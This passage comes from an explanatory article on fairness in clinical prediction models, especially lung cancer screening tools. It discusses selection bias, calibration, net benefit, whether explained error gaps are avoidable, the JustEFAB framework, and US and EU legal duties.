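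odds in the sample = true odds × *P*(*S* = 1 | sick) / *P*(*S* = 1 | healthy)

If selection depends only on the patients' features and group, sick and healthy people with the same features are equally likely to be included. The ratio is then 1, and the best possible model that uses this information will have correct scores for the full population. If selection also depends on the outcome, the scores will be wrong. The effect on two people with a true risk of 10%, one from each group, can be calculated from the selection rates in the simulations of Pfohl and colleagues:

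| Selection depends on | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Features or group only | 10% | 10% |
| Outcome only (80% of sick and 40% of healthy people selected) | 18% | 18% |
| Outcome and group (80% of healthy people selected, but 50% of sick people in A and 25% in B) | 6.5% | 3.4% |

In the second case, the scores are too high, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in both groups. In the third, the model underestimates risk more in group B, so a given score corresponds to a higher risk in that group. Testing the model on more data from the same selected sample would not reveal this, because the scores match the outcomes in that sample.

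Separation is even less robust. Pfohl and colleagues can guarantee it in the full population only if the disease looks the same in both groups, the model does not use group membership, and selection does not depend on the group. They conclude that error-rate comparisons and tests that condition on risk factors may both be invalid unless researchers state how selection worked.

NLST's formal admission rules are a relatively favourable case because they depend on recorded features. But no calculation can recover the risk of people with 20 pack-years from a sample that contains none. A model that uses only the scan also lacks the age and smoking history that determined admission, so its scores carry over to people outside the trial only if these factors add no information about cancer risk beyond what the scan shows.

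Samples from hospital records can be selected on the outcome. In the Chicago study, Zakkar and colleagues could not use a recent scan to test a six-year prediction unless the patient already had a cancer diagnosis. They removed 4,884 of 5,980 scans for this reason, compared with 1,082 of 11,980 in their NLST test data. Removing only scans from patients without a diagnosis raises the share of patients with cancer in the sample, and raises it more in groups with more recent scans.

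### Outside cohorts and reweighting

Testing a rule in a second cohort can show how much its error rates depend on how the cohort was selected. Potter and colleagues found that 28% of women without lung cancer in the Black Women's Health Study qualified for screening under their 20-year rule, compared with 71% of Black people without lung cancer in the Southern Community Cohort. The rates differed mainly because far more people in the southern cohort had smoked for decades and still smoked or had quit recently.

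Researchers can also reweight a sample to resemble the target population. Inverse probability weighting weights each participant by 1 divided by the estimated probability that such a person would be in the sample, so people from under-represented groups count more. Feng, Guida and colleagues used this method to check their results. Wong reports in *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* that the ratio of predicted to observed cancers was generally higher for Black participants after weighting. Part of the models' underestimation may therefore reflect who joined the cohorts.

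The weights depend on assumptions about what affected entry into the study. If people with a family history of lung cancer are more likely to volunteer and the researchers don't record this, weighting by age, race and smoking will not correct for their overrepresentation. Researchers should list everything they think affected entry, including factors they could not measure. Reweighting also can't represent people whom the eligibility rules excluded altogether. To find out whether Sybil works as well for Black people with 20 pack-years as for white people with 40, researchers need scans from both groups.

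## What is owed to patients when a gap is explained

Suppose the data are sound and emphysema fully explains why one group has more false alarms than another. By the three-premise argument, the gap reflects the patients' needs and is fair. But a different model might make fewer mistakes on scans with emphysema, in which case the extra false alarms also reflect the quality of the original model.

### When a poor model passes

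In the earlier example, half of one group and a quarter of the other had emphysema. The model raised false alarms for 40% of cancer-free people with emphysema and 20% of those without it, so the groups' false positive rates were 30% and 25%. If a better model lowered the 40% rate to 25%, the groups' rates would be 22.5% and about 21%, and the gap would shrink from five percentage points to just over one. Most of the original gap was therefore avoidable, even though emphysema explained all of it.

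Pfohl and colleagues point out that, under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership passes a test that conditions on its features, however poor its predictions. Even a model that gave its highest scores to the smallest nodules would pass. The test therefore can't distinguish a gap due to patient mix alone from one that a badly fitted model has made worse. They leave this problem to future work.

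A poorly fitted model can burden one group more than another even if it treats them identically. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), a theoretical paper, explains that groups sharing a model also share its estimation errors, but an error matters more to a group if it affects more of that group's patients. If developers had few scans with emphysema and misjudged its effect, the group with more emphysema would get more of the bad predictions. Adding scans of people with emphysema, from any group, would help.

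### Avoidable and unavoidable errors

An error is unavoidable if even the best possible model would make it with the information available. Nobody has that model to compare with, so researchers have to look for signs that the existing one could be more accurate.

Developers can test whether more scans would lower the false positive rate for people with emphysema by training the model on a quarter, a half and then all of their scans. Each time, they set the threshold to find the same share of cancers and record the rate. If the rate is still falling when all the scans are used, more scans would probably lower it further. If it has levelled off, the scans may not contain enough information, or this type of model may be unable to use the information they contain. Training another type of model on the same scans can help distinguish these explanations.

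An existing model with fewer errors is more direct evidence that some errors were avoidable. Among cancer-free people without a diploma, PanCan2b raised 64 false alarms per 100 people and Venkadesh21 raised 45, so a hospital able to use Venkadesh21 could have avoided about 19 of the 64. Switching would help graduates slightly more, lowering their rate from 55% to 33%. The gap between the groups would therefore grow from 9 points to 12, but people without a diploma would still be better off with Venkadesh21.

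Researchers can also compare a model with expert readers. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, describe this comparison for IDx-DR, a system that detects eye damage from diabetes. Three experts who had not seen the system's output read each image, and their majority view was the final diagnosis. To succeed, the system had to exceed a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. Its developers noted that ophthalmologists had achieved sensitivities of only 33% to 73% under similar conditions.

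When emphysema explains a gap, radiologists could read a mixture of scans without knowing the model's output or who had cancer. If they raised fewer false alarms than the model for people with emphysema and found just as many cancers, many of the model's errors were avoidable. If they did no better than the model, the errors might still be avoidable, because software can detect patterns that radiologists can't, as the research on race in X-rays showed. McCradden and colleagues add that current practice may not serve all patients well, so a model that matches it could entrench existing disparities.

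An error can be avoidable without being unfair, because the burden of preventing it may outweigh the benefit. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proportionate approach, in which the demands of fairness depend on what is ethically justifiable and technically feasible. A hospital that could prevent many false alarms by switching to an affordable model has a much stronger duty to act than one that would have to wait years for new scans.

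### Net benefit

Someone who accepts that an explained gap can be avoidable may still oppose forcing the error rates to be equal. The main reason is that this can make patients worse off, which researchers often measure by net benefit:

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP is the number of false positives, *N* is the number of people and *t* is the decision threshold. At a threshold of 6%, each false positive has 0.0638 times the weight of a detected cancer.

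Take the earlier example in which 2% of people with small nodules and 10% of those with large ones had cancer. By flagging every large nodule, the model found 20 cancers in group A, with 180 false alarms, and 50 in group B, with 450. The net benefit per 1,000 people is:

- Group A: 20 − 180 × 0.0638 = 8.5
- Group B: 50 − 450 × 0.0638 = 21.3

Group B gains more than twice as much from the model, although its false positive rate is 48% and group A's is 19%. The hospital could equalise these rates by following up fewer people in group B or more people in group A:

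| Policy | Net benefit in group A | Net benefit in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up every large nodule | 8.5 | 21.3 |
| Follow up only 195 of group B's 500 large nodules | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Follow up 287 of group A's small nodules as well as every large one | −3.7 | 21.3 |

Ignoring large nodules in group B takes away most of that group's benefit. Following up small nodules in group A leaves that group worse off than it would be with no follow-up at all. Neither change helps anyone, which critics call levelling down.

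The result depends on the threshold. If nine false alarms in group B did as much harm as detecting one cancer did good, the right threshold for that group would be 10%, and the model's net benefit for the group would be 50 − 450/9, or zero. A hospital that uses the same threshold for everyone assumes that a false alarm does about as much harm in every group, which may be untrue if some patients have to pay for their own follow-up scans.

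Net benefit also depends on accurate risk estimates, which is one reason some researchers regard calibration as a principle of fairness. When a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group, a common threshold treats people with equal risk alike. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* gives the example of a diabetes model that ignores race and ethnicity and therefore misjudges some groups' risk. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would be screened when they could expect more harm than good from it.

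### Comparing benefits between groups

Ordinary net benefit is a poor way to compare groups, because it leaves out how much disease each group has to begin with. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, but it does more harm where the disease is more common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this with a measure they call subgroup net benefit:

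subgroup net benefit = 1 − *π* + *λ* × net benefit

Here *π* is the prevalence of the disease, and *λ* is the share of its harm that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if nobody has the disease or gets needless treatment, and 0 if everyone has the disease and goes untreated. For lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues set *λ* to 0.20, based on the reduction in deaths.

In the nodule example, 3.6% of group A and 6% of group B have cancer. Without the model, the groups' health scores are 9,640 and 9,400 per 10,000 people. With it, they are 9,657 and 9,443. The model narrows the difference in health between the groups from 240 to 214, even though its error rates are very unequal.

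Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect in UK Biobank, a large health study. They developed lung cancer models using data from 480,488 people and simulated offering a scan to everyone with a six-year risk of at least 1.5%. The score rose from 9,933 to 9,938 per 10,000 for the most deprived fifth of participants and from 9,975 to 9,976 for the least deprived fifth. Scanning people at random also narrowed the difference slightly, but by harming every group.

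### What equalising error rates did in practice

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how much equalising error rates harms models that help doctors decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. They used US insurance claims to predict heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease over ten years. During training, they penalised the models for differences in error rates between racial and ethnic groups, and varied the strength of the penalty.

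Without a penalty, Black patients had the highest sensitivity and false positive rate and Asian patients had the lowest, consistent with how common the outcome was in each group. Strong penalties brought the rates closer together but reduced net benefit in every group. Most of the loss came from poor calibration, because the scores bunched around the average risk, so adjusting the thresholds recovered part of the loss. Mild penalties reduced net benefit little or not at all, and improved calibration.

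This is good evidence against insisting on full equality, but not against trying to reduce a gap. The study also assumed that records were equally accurate for every group and that any number of people could be treated.

Equalising error rates may also make no measurable difference to patients. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied UTICalc, which estimates the risk that a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. If the risk is at least 2%, it recommends taking a urine sample through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The developers removed race from the model and added the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. In the test data, this cut the average difference in sensitivity between Black and other children from 44 percentage points to 14.

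With the change, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Yet Anderson and colleagues estimated the average value of the likely outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.950 with either version, and the difference between the groups did not change significantly.

They conclude that a model can have equal sensitivity across groups without leading to equal outcomes. However, their data don't show that the change was useless. The test set was small, and they based the value of each outcome on medical bills. They counted a missed infection as the cost of another emergency visit and a course of antibiotics, leaving out the child's pain and possible kidney damage. Including these would give missed infections more weight and might change the result.

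### When unequal error rates still matter

*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) draws on John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to argue for separation (equal error rates across groups) when a model helps allocate limited resources. On this view, people with similar medical needs should have a similar chance of being identified, whatever their background. In the nodule example, the model finds 83% of the cancers in group B but only 56% of those in group A. The group A patients whose cancers it misses need treatment as much as group B patients with cancer.

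The hospital can reply that this patient's nodule was small and that nobody could have distinguished it from the many harmless ones. That is a good answer only if the error was unavoidable. If a blood test or a better model could have found the cancer at reasonable cost, the patient has a legitimate complaint, even though nodule size explains the gap.

Which errors matter most depends on what follows the prediction. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou et al., 2024), a review of fairness measures, describes covid-19 screening in emergency departments as a case for equalising both kinds of error across groups, because missed infections can leave some groups without proper monitoring and false alarms lead to unnecessary tests. In such cases, the best way to equalise errors is to improve predictions for the group with more of them, which does not require worsening anyone else's care.

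### JustEFAB's three values

Gaur and colleagues used the JustEFAB framework to decide which gaps were fair. Its three guiding values, predictive accuracy, formal justice and distributive justice, can lead to different conclusions about an explained gap.

A developer who puts predictive accuracy first would worry about an explained gap mainly if better predictions were possible. Formal justice means treating like cases alike. An explained gap meets this standard if the patients being compared are alike in the ways that matter. But a model that performs equally badly for everyone with emphysema also meets it.

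Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens are shared, and it can support doing more for people who are already worse off. It may therefore require action on an explained gap, especially when injustice caused the risk factor. Such action need not leave other patients much worse off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues limited scans to 3% of people and compared the most efficient ways of setting thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. The choice among these changed the most deprived fifth's score by up to 4.2 per 10,000 and the overall score by no more than 0.8 per 10,000.

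JustEFAB uses postpartum depression as an example. In US insurance records, white women are more likely than Black women to have been diagnosed with it or treated for it, although surveys suggest Black women are at least as likely to have symptoms. A model trained on these records may give Black women lower scores, and their shorter histories of mental health treatment may explain the difference statistically.

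If accuracy means matching the records, the developers have nothing to correct, but if it means identifying women who are depressed, they need better information, such as answers to a symptom questionnaire. Formal justice is also a reason to use the questionnaire, because women with the same symptoms should have the same chance of help. Someone concerned with distributive justice might go further and offer extra support to Black women, who have had less access to care.

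JustEFAB also calls for a silent trial before a model affects anyone's care. The hospital runs the model on its current patients, but the doctors treating them don't see the results. Researchers can then check whether the gap exists at that hospital, whether the same risk factor explains it, and whether the doctors avoid mistakes that the model makes. A silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to the model, so a clinical study has to follow. That step matters because, according to reviews that McCradden and colleagues cite, two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care.

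McCradden and colleagues treat a model as one part of a larger set of practices that together help or harm patients. This suggests that hospitals can reduce the harm from unavoidable false alarms, even if the model's gap in false alarms remains. For example, a radiologist could recheck flagged scans from people with emphysema before anyone contacts them, and the hospital could make follow-up scans quick and free.

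### Legal duties in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. Since May 2025, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

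In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) states that the other provisions remain in force, which appears to leave the duties on decision tools in place. But KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the health department has removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the main federal ban on racial discrimination in funded programmes. Most performance gaps are unintended, so this could make the ban harder to enforce against a model with a racial gap. It isn't yet clear how the change will affect the rule on decision tools.

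A hospital's duty to look for risky tools depends on a model's inputs, not its error rates. PanCan2b uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it. Sybil and Venkadesh21 use only scans, so the duty might not cover them despite their performance gaps. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule does not cover gaps between people with different levels of education.

The rule does not exempt gaps that clinical factors explain, but medical reasons can still count. In its commentary on the rule, the department wrote that race as an input would attract more scrutiny than age, which is more likely to have an evidence-based clinical purpose. A hospital could use a conditioned comparison as part of its defence, but the rule does not make it sufficient.

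### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on developers. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that represent the intended patients well enough. They must also examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

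These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year.

The Act does not require equal error rates, and it has no specific exception for clinically explained gaps. A clinical justification could still matter under EU discrimination law, whose test resembles the one in the UK's Equality Act. Finding cancer is a legitimate aim, but the means must also be necessary. A gap that a developer could greatly reduce at little cost would be hard to defend on that ground.
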